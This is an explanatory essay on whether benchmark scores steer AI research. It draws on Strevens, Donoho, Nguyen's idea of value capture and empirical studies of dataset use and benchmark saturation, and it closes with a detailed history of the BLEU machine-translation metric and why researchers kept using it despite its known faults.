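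He illustrates the rule with a fictional quarrel set around 1830. Professor Capulet believes that heat is a fluid, and Professor Montague believes it is the motion of small particles. They disagree about how the sun's heat crosses empty space. Since there are no particles there to move, Montague suggests that the heat travels as rays. They agree to test this by putting a pane of glass in a vacuum chamber, since rays should pass straight through the glass and a fluid should slow down. If the heat passes straight through, Capulet can still reply that the glass has tiny holes, and they can test that with more panes.

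Neither professor has to give up after any one experiment. Strevens writes that the rule's function is "not so much to resolve the dispute as to prolong it". The two agree only on procedure, but that is enough to make them compete by producing data. His real-life example is Andrew Schally, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on brain hormones. Schally estimated that he had processed tissue from 160,000 pigs to obtain less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. Strevens credits his persistence partly to a desire to win.

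Hardt has adapted the iron rule to machine learning. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) summarises his version as accepting any approach that improves benchmark performance. Two researchers may disagree about whether a network resembles the brain, but both accept the test result. Like Strevens's rule, this frees people from arguing about what counts as a legitimate move. Strevens compares the effect to chess, where players put all their energy into the game because nobody debates the rules.

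Unlike Strevens's rule, a leaderboard picks a winner at once. Competitors on a benchmark all take the same test whatever they disagree about, whereas Capulet and Montague devise each new test to fit their disagreement. Their experiments also bear on an explanation of heat, while a model can come first without anyone knowing why. Strevens's argument therefore supports benchmarks as a way to turn rivalry into work, but it gives much less support to the idea that the winner has the better theory.

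The shared test can also favour one side. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that comparisons between types of model are laden with assumptions that belong to one type. For instance, a test that limits training data favours methods that learn from few examples, while one with unlimited data and processors favours large neural networks. The choice of test can therefore settle part of the dispute in advance. Campolo makes the related point that evaluation results alone cannot explain why a community chose a particular benchmark.

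For a score to end an argument, the loser also has to believe it is genuine. Donoho says machine learning achieves this through what he calls frictionless reproducibility. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in challenges with a common metric and a public leaderboard. When all of this is online, a sceptic can repeat an experiment within minutes of hearing about it and then try to improve on it.

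Donoho thinks shared data, shared code and a common challenge are all necessary. The Netflix Prize had shared data and a leaderboard, but teams did not generally share their code. In some medical research, scientists publish their methods but cannot release patients' records. Elsewhere researchers share data and code without a challenge, and so have no common target to draw a large group's attention. He says progress is noticeably slower in fields that lack one of the three, and credits the combination for AI's recent advances. Its effect is hard to separate from that of growing computing power, which he estimates has increased perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. His narrower claim, that easy reproduction speeds up the spread of ideas, is easier to accept. Reproduction gives researchers good reason to believe that a score is real, although they still have to decide whether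 the task is worth doing.

### From using a score to caring about it

People who start using a score for practical reasons can come to want it for its own sake. The standard example outside AI is the study by sociologists Wendy Nelson Espeland and Michael Sauder of how American law schools responded to the rankings in U.S. News & World Report. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses it in his book *The Score* (2026). According to SuperSummary's outline of the book, law schools used to have different missions, and applicants had to think about which one suited them. After the rankings appeared, schools put resources into improving the numbers, and applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school. *A philosopher's case for living playfully without keeping score* (Rothfeld, 2026) quotes Nguyen's observation that schools encouraged people with little chance of admission to apply, because rejecting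 more applicants raised a school's position.

A ranking can also change what it ranks. In an interview with Bloomberg Government, *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings*, the legal commentator David Lat said that deans often dismiss the rankings but have to care about them because other people do. Higher-ranked schools attract more applications, and a former dean said that rankings even affect the quality of the articles in a school's law review, since authors choose where to publish. A school that climbs for a trivial reason may therefore become better. If Donoho is right about AlexNet, something similar happened to neural networks, whose early win brought the investment that improved them.

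Nguyen calls the change in people's motives value capture. In his account, someone who has rich and subtle values, or is developing them, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then takes over her practical reasoning. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends of a relative who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long European holiday with her. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

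Value capture requires more than using a number as a stand-in for something else. Nguyen excludes cases where people keep a proxy "under full reflective control", choosing it, monitoring it and changing it in light of their fuller values. The doctoral student who raises her system's accuracy to satisfy reviewers, while knowing that patients need better recall, has not undergone value capture. She would risk it if she stopped asking about the patients, or if she came to think that System A really was better because its accuracy was higher.

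Nguyen thinks we are vulnerable because clear, simple values have an advantage in private thought and public justification. In a laboratory meeting, "two points higher" is easier to defend than "more careful with faint lesions", even when the second matters more. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts that Nguyen, while pursuing his own profession's metrics, grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy, before he gave up the metrics and followed his curiosity.

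*The Score* also asks why points are enjoyable in games and deadening in institutions. Part of Nguyen's answer is that players adopt a game's goal for the sake of the struggle and can drop it when the game ends. This distinction helps test Orr and Kang's description of machine learning as a sport. The Netflix Prize felt like one, with more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries, who kept refreshing the leaderboard in the last hours. But researchers also use benchmark results in papers, job applications and claims about scientific progress, so they can't leave a result behind as easily as a chess player leaves a game.

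Campolo suggests that benchmarks reduce conflict because they motivate researchers as well as discipline them. He cites a talk in which Liberman called researchers' constant self-testing "addictive" and compared it to a gambling game. Researchers could also put their deeper disagreements aside as long as they accepted the benchmark.

Campolo suggests that this also changes what progress means, because the state of the art keeps moving. When scores approach the maximum, researchers build a harder test, so a field can keep improving without its members agreeing on what the improvement is for. Campolo calls these ideas hypotheses and supports them with history and interpretation. Neither he nor Nguyen measures how many AI researchers have changed their values or their choice of topics because of scores.

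### The case for public scores

Researchers who gave up scores might defer to famous laboratories, or to whoever argued best, rather than return to richer values. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* criticizes benchmarks but warns that the alternative is "rhetorical argument and incomparable anecdotes", and AI's first thirty years lend some support to that warning.

A public test lets someone without a reputation prove a famous group wrong. Hardt writes that "David beat Goliath on reasoning benchmarks" and that the news shook stock markets around the world. He was evidently referring to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek, although it was not a tiny start-up, and its scores caught the attention of investors in larger American companies. DeepSeek also published the model, so other people could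 test it without relying on the company's figures.

Critics of AI like to write papers claiming that some outcome cannot be predicted from some data. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht advises against this, because a high-school student may change the setup slightly, make the prediction and mock the critic online. The student needs only a result that other people can check, not a degree or an invitation to a conference. This is an advantage over a system in which senior researchers decide whose ideas deserve attention.

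Public scores treat unknown researchers more fairly than they treat undeveloped ideas. Lotfi and colleagues describe how established methods come with years of tuning and software. If the student has a new method rather than a clever adjustment, she may have to rebuild much of this before her method can compete. On the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting data into classes, looked stronger than neural networks. The field turned to them, but neural networks later overtook them with more data and faster processors. The scores correctly showed which systems worked better at the time, but they were a poor guide to which approach had more room to improve.

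*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) proposes, as a remedy, judging ideas by small experiments designed to reveal how a method works. The paper acknowledges the objection that researchers may unconsciously tune such experiments to confirm a story they already like. A public benchmark offers some protection because the researcher usually did not design it. The proposal is most persuasive as an addition to benchmarks, which is how the paper presents it. An experiment that shows why a method works can justify further effort on it before it outperforms other methods on a benchmark.

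### When the evidence fails

Suppose the hospital buys new cameras, and everyone learns that results on the old skin images no longer predict how well a system works in practice. Researchers can no longer reasonably treat the score as evidence about patients. But the doctoral student still wants to compare her work with 40 other groups' work, and her reviewers still ask for the old figure. If the advantage of a new benchmark rises from 30 points to 35, it is still less than the 40 she would lose by switching alone. So she keeps using the old images, and the other groups do too, for the same reason.

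Researchers can have reason to pursue a higher score without being mistaken about the test, so publishing a flaw in a metric may do little to end its use. A researcher stops treating the score as good evidence as soon as she learns of the flaw. But she still has reason to use the same metric as everyone else until enough researchers abandon it together, and she is still rewarded for high scores until reviewers, employers and funders change what they ask for. Machine translation researchers, for example, kept using a metric called BLEU for years after they knew its faults.

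Law school rankings have survived much more open opposition. Yale and other schools boycotted them, and a commentary reposted in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) argued that the boycott and the changes made in response had ruined any use the rankings once had. Yet the April 2026 edition attracted wide attention when the top school changed for the first time in decades. In TaxProf Blog's *Access Lex Offers a New Ranking System* (2026), researchers complain that people still read such changes in rank as changes in quality, although the measures do not isolate what a school contributes to its students' success.

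A reward can also persist after the reason for it has weakened, as the Netflix Prize did. By the time a team reached the target, Netflix cared much less about predicting star ratings, but the contest's terms had not changed, so it paid the winners anyway.

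## How strong is the evidence that metrics steer research?

There is good evidence that AI researchers report benchmark scores and present high ones as achievements. There is much less evidence that they choose topics because of those scores, and it comes mainly from a few interviews. The main studies do not test whether the field would have developed differently without its metrics.

These claims are easy to confuse. A doctoral student who works on skin images may report her system's accuracy in every paper, although she chose the topic because her father had melanoma. If she chose it because a ready-made benchmark promised quick publications, then the metric steered her. Even then, hospitals might have paid someone else to do the same research without the benchmark.

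### What influential papers praise

The most detailed study of the values expressed in machine-learning papers covers work from 2008 to 2019, so it is now partly out of date. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) selected the 100 most highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

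Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). But 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need that the work might serve, and only 4% rigorously explained how it would serve one. Some writers give a lower figure for performance, such as the 87% in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites the 2021 version of the study. The published version has 96%.

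Birhane and colleagues also found that the papers consistently used "performance" to mean correctness averaged over individual predictions, as with the accuracy of Systems A and B. The papers also used general words such as "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy. This is the study's most direct evidence that scores shape what researchers count as success, because a writer who equates progress with higher accuracy does not count improvements that the metric misses.

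The annotation was reasonably consistent. Pairs of annotators agreed 87.0% of the time, although some of that agreement would arise by chance. A chance-corrected measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.45, which the paper calls moderate. Other annotators might have sorted some sentences differently, but they would be unlikely to overturn a figure as high as 96%.

The choice of papers limits the study more than the annotation does. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these influence other researchers, so the results may not hold for less cited ones. If record-breaking papers attract more citations, they will make up a larger share of the sample than of the field. The study also has no comparison with another discipline. Battery engineers presumably praise performance in most of their papers too, whether or not they have leaderboards.

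Birhane and colleagues point out that authors write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers. The student with the melanoma story would leave that story out and lead with her accuracy score. The study is therefore strong evidence of what researchers think their colleagues will accept as an achievement, but weak evidence of why they took up the work.

*Metaethical Perspectives* describes a feedback loop in which emphasis on performance measures influences later research and pushes the field further towards performance. This is plausible, but counting values in published papers cannot show it. One would at least want to know whether papers that stress performance do better afterwards. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) studies such values in more areas of computer science, but leaves for future work whether they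 are associated with citations or funding.

### Many papers, few datasets

Researchers' choice of datasets is better evidence than their choice of words, because it shows what they did. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studies these choices using records from Papers With Code, a public repository of machine-learning papers, datasets and results. Its main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in 133 task communities, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition, with trends from 2015 to 2020. Koch also wrote the history of AI's three eras with Peterson.

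To measure how far a community relied on a few datasets, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community uses *n* datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of times it uses dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets. G cannot reach 1 when there are few datasets, so Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1). The corrected coefficient is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if every paper uses the same one. For example, if a community uses one dataset 28 times and three others 4 times each, the corrected coefficient is 0.60.

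That was also the median for real communities in 2020. After adjusting for community size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. It rose less in language research, and whether it rose there at all depended on the details of the statistical model.

Many of the popular datasets came from other tasks. The table gives the median community in each area.

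| | Papers using a dataset from another task | Datasets made for the community's own task |
|---|---|---|
| All communities | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Outside language research, a typical community made more than half of its datasets itself, but most of its papers used datasets borrowed from other communities. Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers using a dataset made for that purpose. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

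These figures show that researchers concentrated on a few tests, as one would expect if each wanted to compare results with everyone else. But researchers can choose a topic first and a test afterward, and the borrowing suggests that they often do. Those who wanted to generate images used whatever pictures were available instead of waiting for an image-generation benchmark. On this evidence, benchmarks may influence how researchers pursue a topic more than which topic they choose.

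Koch and colleagues suggest that a few elite institutions could use benchmarks to shape the field's agenda, but say that empirical support for this is beyond the scope of their paper. They also give reasons for concentration that don't involve such influence. Some data, such as medical records and self-driving car logs, are expensive or hard to obtain, and a community has to use a benchmark heavily for a while to learn whether it is good. The study's own records are also imperfect, because volunteers supplied many of them and task labels can be subjective.

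### Who sets records, and on which tests

Benchmark results can help show who responds to metrics. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) linked around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code to the people and institutions behind them. They found that long-running collaborations between universities and companies dominated the records. *AI research risks and opportunities* (AI Watch, 2021), a European Commission summary of the work, adds that communities that included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were more likely to beat a benchmark.

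Companies had more computers and data than universities, so they could have set more records without caring more about scores. Some teams also reported scores without setting records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think results below the best score capture an important and useful part of the field's activity, and they recommend that competitions and conferences also consider technical innovation and the use of resources.

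The 25 benchmarks were more popular than most. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in 947 language and vision tasks, also using data from Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the rest. Some results may be missing from the repository, but publishing a benchmark is evidently not enough to make researchers work on it.

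Ott and colleagues grouped the histories of the best scores by shape where there were enough results. This gave them 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the benchmarks they started with. The best score kept rising in 460 of the histories, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat for a while before jumping in 241.

The best scores on a benchmark can level off because models have reached the highest score the test allows, because the technology has stalled, or because researchers have lost interest. In the last case the benchmark no longer steers research, but a chart of its best scores looks much the same as it would if many teams were still trying hard to beat them. Ott and colleagues write that benchmarks steer progress as well as measure it. Their maps show when and where scores improved, which is consistent with steering but does not establish it.

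### Newer benchmarks for language models

These studies describe a period when researchers mostly claimed record scores in academic papers. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), companies' press releases and blog posts now largely define the state of the art, for researchers as well as the public. Patterns from 2015 to 2020 may therefore be a poor guide to how scores influence research today.

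Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used more recent material. They read 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, along with widely cited papers, and assembled 60 text benchmarks for language models. Then they calculated how far each one still separated the five best models. The calculation divides the gap between the first and the fifth score by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If *R* is the answer, the saturation index is

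S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, so you can learn little from the ranking at the top. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

The number 29 depends a good deal on how the saturation index treats test length. Normally, uncertainty shrinks as a test gets longer. Because a few of the benchmarks are very large, Akhtar and colleagues weakened this effect by using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.94 (very high saturation) with the square root and about 0.13 (low saturation) with the full number. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of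 the five saturation categories. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Saturation does not by itself show that developers have been aiming at these tests. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed target squeezes the top scores together, but they say their analysis does not identify the cause. If aiming were the main cause, saturation should be worse on the benchmarks that attract the most attention. After allowing for age, they found no significant link between saturation and citations. They also found no significant link with how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports (the correlation was 0.05). With 60 benchmarks, they could have missed a modest effect.

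They describe age as one of the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although that simple trend was not statistically significant. In any case, another explanation fits the role of age equally well. If models improve at most tasks every year, they will eventually do well on an old test even if nobody has tried to raise the score on it.

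The other strong predictor, test size, is linked to the index partly because of how the index is calculated. A longer test lowers the uncertainty, which lowers the index. The finding that keeping test questions secret makes no difference is based on only four benchmarks with private tests.

### What researchers say about their choices

Interviewers can ask people directly whether scores affect their decisions. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on what they could conclude from a better score.

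The researchers generally accepted a better score as progress. One PhD student said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher", and the head of an AI team said that a paper that failed to beat the benchmark would not get published. The acceptance of the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks shows that this is not always true, but a researcher who believes it has a reason to choose work that can beat the benchmark.

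People in product and policy jobs wanted more than a comparison. A software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product. A policy researcher needed to know what a system could do in absolute terms, not just whether it beat another system. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people. The exceptions were cases where the metric closely matched the work. An interviewee who built speech recognisers found benchmarks helpful because the word error rate measured what he was trying to reduce.

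A bad score mattered more than a good one because it could stop a model from going further. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This is some evidence that scores affect which work continues, but it doesn't show whether they affect which work people start.

The clearest statement about choice of topic came from a PhD student, who said that a public dataset "attracts technical people to work on that problem". The student was describing other people's behaviour, and the many neglected benchmarks that Ott and colleagues counted show that researchers often aren't attracted in this way. Hardy and colleagues warn against generalising too far from their interviews, because they recruited through professional networks, social media and recommendations, and most of their interviewees were men.

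A smaller study suggests the pressure depends on the subfield. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists, five of them PhD students, recruited through the University of Waterloo and by recommendation. All three who worked on language said reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models. The two who studied how people interact with computers reported no such expectation. Neither did the two who worked on computer systems and privacy, where reviewers look for theoretical guarantees instead.

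Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards before the study. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues to choose a model. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, for example to narrow down the options before testing a few models themselves. These findings concern how researchers choose tools, however, and are only weak evidence of how they choose research topics.

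One language researcher did describe scores affecting their choice of topic: they looked for areas that the leaderboards covered badly, rather than competing on tests where the top systems already had similar scores. If many researchers do this, benchmarks steer some work away from the topics they test, and a study that counts only papers with benchmark results will miss that work.

These interviews are also hard to reconcile with the counts of datasets. Only language researchers told Sadeghi and colleagues about pressure to match the best models, yet Koch and colleagues found the weakest trend towards relying on fewer datasets in language communities. The difference may mean nothing, since the two studies are years apart and three people are a tiny sample. Reviewers may also be able to insist on a comparison with the best systems even as the number of tests grows.

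Sadeghi and colleagues say that their sample is too small to support general claims, and that interviews record what people say they do rather than what they do. One person carried out and analysed all the interviews. People may also not know what influenced them. This is a serious problem here because, if Nguyen is right about value capture, a researcher whose values have shifted towards the score may sincerely say that she works on the most important problem.

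### The missing comparison

Testing whether metrics changed the course of AI would require comparing the field with a similar one that lacked them. AI's first thirty years are a poor substitute because computers were far weaker and data much scarcer. Several things besides metrics also changed in the years that matter most, and each could have produced the same pattern by itself.

Computing power and data are the most obvious alternative explanations. Graphics processors and millions of labelled photographs would have made large neural networks more useful even if no one had ranked them, so researchers would have had good reason to switch to them.

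The effect of commercial demand is harder to separate from the effect of metrics, because the same funders can pay for both the benchmark and the research. Koch and colleagues found that companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of eight leading face recognition datasets. If these funders wanted face recognition, they would probably have supported work on it without a shared benchmark. Companies also became more involved in the research itself. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–2009 to 55% ten years later in Birhane and colleagues' sample.

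Demand may also steer research through metrics, as it did when DARPA turned its interest in speech into a scored task. That benchmark had a real effect, but DARPA might have achieved the same effect by other means, such as hiring engineers to build what it wanted. The benchmark accounts for some, but not all, of what followed.

A natural experiment could help, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that changes the metrics for some of them and not for others. The introduction of a benchmark is seldom a good natural experiment, because people tend to build benchmarks for problems that are already attracting interest. If papers on the topic then increase, that interest may explain both the benchmark and the increase.

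The withdrawal of a dataset offers a more promising test, provided that the reason for it has little to do with interest in the topic. MS-Celeb-1M, a widely used collection of faces, may qualify because its owners withdrew it after a privacy controversy. Suppose that papers on face recognition then fell from 200 a year to 150, while papers on a similar vision task, whose datasets remained available, fell from 200 to 190. If the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the withdrawal accounts for 40 of the 50 lost papers. Koch and colleagues mention that the dataset was no longer available, but do not make this comparison.

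The controversy would complicate the result, because it may have put researchers off face recognition as well as removing the data. Researchers who already had a copy could also have kept using it. A benchmark that loses credibility for a technical reason avoids the first problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, reject some correct solutions. Such reports make a score less credible without reducing companies' demand for software that can program. If researchers dropped the benchmark but kept working on the same problems, they probably hadn't chosen those problems because of the score.

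Even a clean result would concern only one benchmark. Face-recognition researchers who lost MS-Celeb-1M could compete on another dataset, so the comparison would show how much MS-Celeb-1M mattered to them, but not what they would have studied without performance scores.

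## Why did machine translation keep using BLEU after its faults were known?

BLEU scores a machine translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human translation of the same text. By 2006 researchers had published serious objections to it, but in 2020 nearly every paper that compared translation systems still reported it. It was easy to compute, reviewers expected it, and it let researchers compare new results with old ones. For most of that time, the alternatives that were as easy to use were only slightly better.

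Papineni and three colleagues at IBM developed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", to stand in for human raters. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so a developer who changes a system several times a day can't ask for new ones after every change. Papineni (2002) described BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good".

### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of *n* words. BLEU's precision for one-word runs, *p*₁, is the share of words in the system's output that also occur in the reference, which is the human translation. The precision for two-word runs is *p*₂, and so on. A run counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't get a perfect score by writing "the" over and over. The full formula is

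BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/n)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the precisions, and *n* is usually 4. BP is the brevity penalty, which is necessary because precision doesn't measure what the output leaves out. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r*, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the cat" has perfect precision for one-word and two-word runs, but its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 6/2), or about 0.14.

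Here are two longer translations of the same sentence, scored only on one-word and two-word runs. Neither is shorter than the reference, so BP is 1 for both.

| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the hat | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.82 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.44 |

The first output puts the cat on the wrong object and the second is acceptable, but the first scores nearly twice as high. It loses credit only for "hat" and the one pair that contains it. The second output loses credit for "a", "was" and "sitting", and for every pair that contains one of them. With the usual runs of one to four words, the first output would score 0.76 and the second would score 0, because it shares no four-word run with the reference.

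Developers, however, add up BLEU's matches over a whole test set, where scoring mistakes on single sentences do little harm if they affect every system about equally. BLEU can therefore be a decent guide to a system even if it is a poor guide to any one sentence. Its designers also meant it to be used with several references, to allow for different wordings, although researchers have recently used only one.

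### The objections of 2006

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that BLEU could in principle rise without any gain that a reader would notice. They supported this mainly with sentences they had constructed by rearranging a system's 18-word translation (counting punctuation marks as words) about a man on his way to a plane for Miami. BLEU checks word order only within runs of words that match the reference, so anyone can cut a sentence wherever two neighbouring words don't appear together in the reference, then shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. A sentence with *k* words and *b* matching pairs can be arranged in at least (*k* − *b*)! ways that score no lower. The Miami sentence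 had 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320 versions, including one that begins "which will he was". People would rate most of these versions far below the original. But a real system is unlikely to produce such sentences, and the researchers called this a theoretical point.

Their evidence for the second claim came from real systems. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency that had scored DARPA's speech contests, one of seven Arabic-to-English entries came first with human judges and sixth on BLEU. Its translation had "will not attend" where a reference translation had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". BLEU gives no credit for such synonyms unless they appear in a reference. The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen between the machine's alternative phrases and edited the result. BLEU accounted for 14% of the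 variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning came through when this entry was included, and 87% when it was left out.

The six other entries were all statistical systems of one type, and their developers had tuned most of them to maximise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore suspected that BLEU was reliable only for comparing similar systems. To test this, they compared statistical systems with Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules. They trained one statistical system on 1/64 of the available data and chose it because its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score suggested.

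The paper recommended that researchers keep using BLEU to track changes to one system and to compare systems of the same type, but not to choose between different approaches. It also said that some earlier research, including attempts to use grammar in translation, might deserve a second look, because those methods had failed to raise BLEU scores and nobody had checked them closely with human judges.

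### How often BLEU agrees with people

Twelve years later, Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human ratings from 34 papers. Reiter compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a measure such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which doctors may use to judge a drug only if it predicts how patients fare. He treated a correlation of at least 0.70 as meaningful, a threshold he borrowed from a German medical institute. Most correlations for whole translation systems met this threshold, but those for single texts, and for programs that generate text rather than translate it, were poor.

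Reiter concluded that BLEU was suitable for its original purpose, helping developers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", but not as a paper's main evidence that a method works. One of his reasons was that the correlation between BLEU scores and human judgments varied widely. At WMT, a yearly conference that runs translation competitions, the correlation for German-to-English news was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German in 2009 it was −0.43, so the systems people preferred tended to have lower scores.

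BLEU's correlation with human judgments depends heavily on which systems enter the competition. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that the correlations before 2013 may have been low because strong rule-based systems took part. By 2016 few of these systems remained, and human judges mostly preferred the statistical ones. BLEU may have agreed with people more often partly because the systems it underrated had left the competition.

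In 2005 one odd entry had hidden BLEU's agreement with human ratings of the other systems, but an outlier can also exaggerate that agreement, as Mathur and colleagues found in the 2019 data. For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems, and 0.81 after they removed two outliers. For English to Kazakh it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The worst case was another metric, YiSi-2, whose correlation for English to German fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Almost any metric can identify a terrible system, so including one raises the correlation without showing that the metric can tell good systems apart.

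Researchers usually want to know only whether a new system beats an older one. Most papers reported gains of one or two points on BLEU's usual 100-point scale, and Mathur and colleagues found that human judges saw a real improvement in only about half of such cases. Even when the gap was three to five points, the two systems were of similar quality about a quarter of the time. Where BLEU showed no significant difference, judges still preferred one system in half of the pairs. A conference that accepted small gains would therefore publish many that were not real, but requiring large gains would mean rejecting good ideas.

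The largest comparison is a Microsoft study, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021). It used 2.3 million ratings by paid bilingual speakers to check how often each metric gave the higher score to whichever of two translation systems people rated higher. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table compares BLEU with chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations.

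| Pairs of systems | Number | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Judges saw a significant difference (5% level) | 1,717 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Judges saw a very clear difference (0.1% level) | 1,176 | 94.6% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Parliamentary debates, significant differences only | 78 | 61.5% | 57.7% | 93.6% |

In the second row of the table, BLEU picked the wrong system in 203 pairs. The median gap between the two systems' BLEU scores in those pairs was 1.3 points, about the size that researchers had long considered large enough to trust. Calling these choices wrong assumes that the human ratings were correct. Kocmi and colleagues cite work suggesting that the crowd workers who rated some WMT translations were less reliable than the best automatic metrics, though their own study did not use crowd workers.

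### Why researchers kept it

The objections had little visible effect on published work. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 translation papers from the leading computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, it was the only evidence of overall translation quality, with no other metric or human evaluation. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, as evidence against BLEU accumulated. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in the same period, but 89% never appeared in another translation paper at those conferences.

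Low cost explains why researchers used an automatic metric instead of paying bilingual speakers, but not why they kept using BLEU. The metric chrF was also free, and Kocmi and colleagues found no year in which BLEU matched human judgments better than chrF did.

Marie and colleagues assume that researchers wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. That wish can keep any shared benchmark in use, because researchers need to report the same metric to compare results. But the comparisons were often less reliable than they looked. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of running the older systems again, even though a BLEU score depends on details such as how a program separates words from punctuation. When Marie and colleagues processed the same Japanese-to-English translation in different common ways, its score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8, a wider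 gap than the improvement most papers claimed. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, standardizes these details, but many papers still did not use it.

People also felt they knew what a BLEU score meant. Researchers called differences "small" or "large" as if everyone agreed on the scale. Google Cloud tells customers in *The BLEU translation quality metric* that a score of 30 to 40 means "understandable to good translations" and that quality above 60 is often better than human. A new metric lacks a familiar scale, even if it ranks systems more accurately.

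Reviewers also helped keep BLEU in use. Marie and colleagues quote a 2017 reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR, a rival metric, but not BLEU. One review can't show how common this attitude was.

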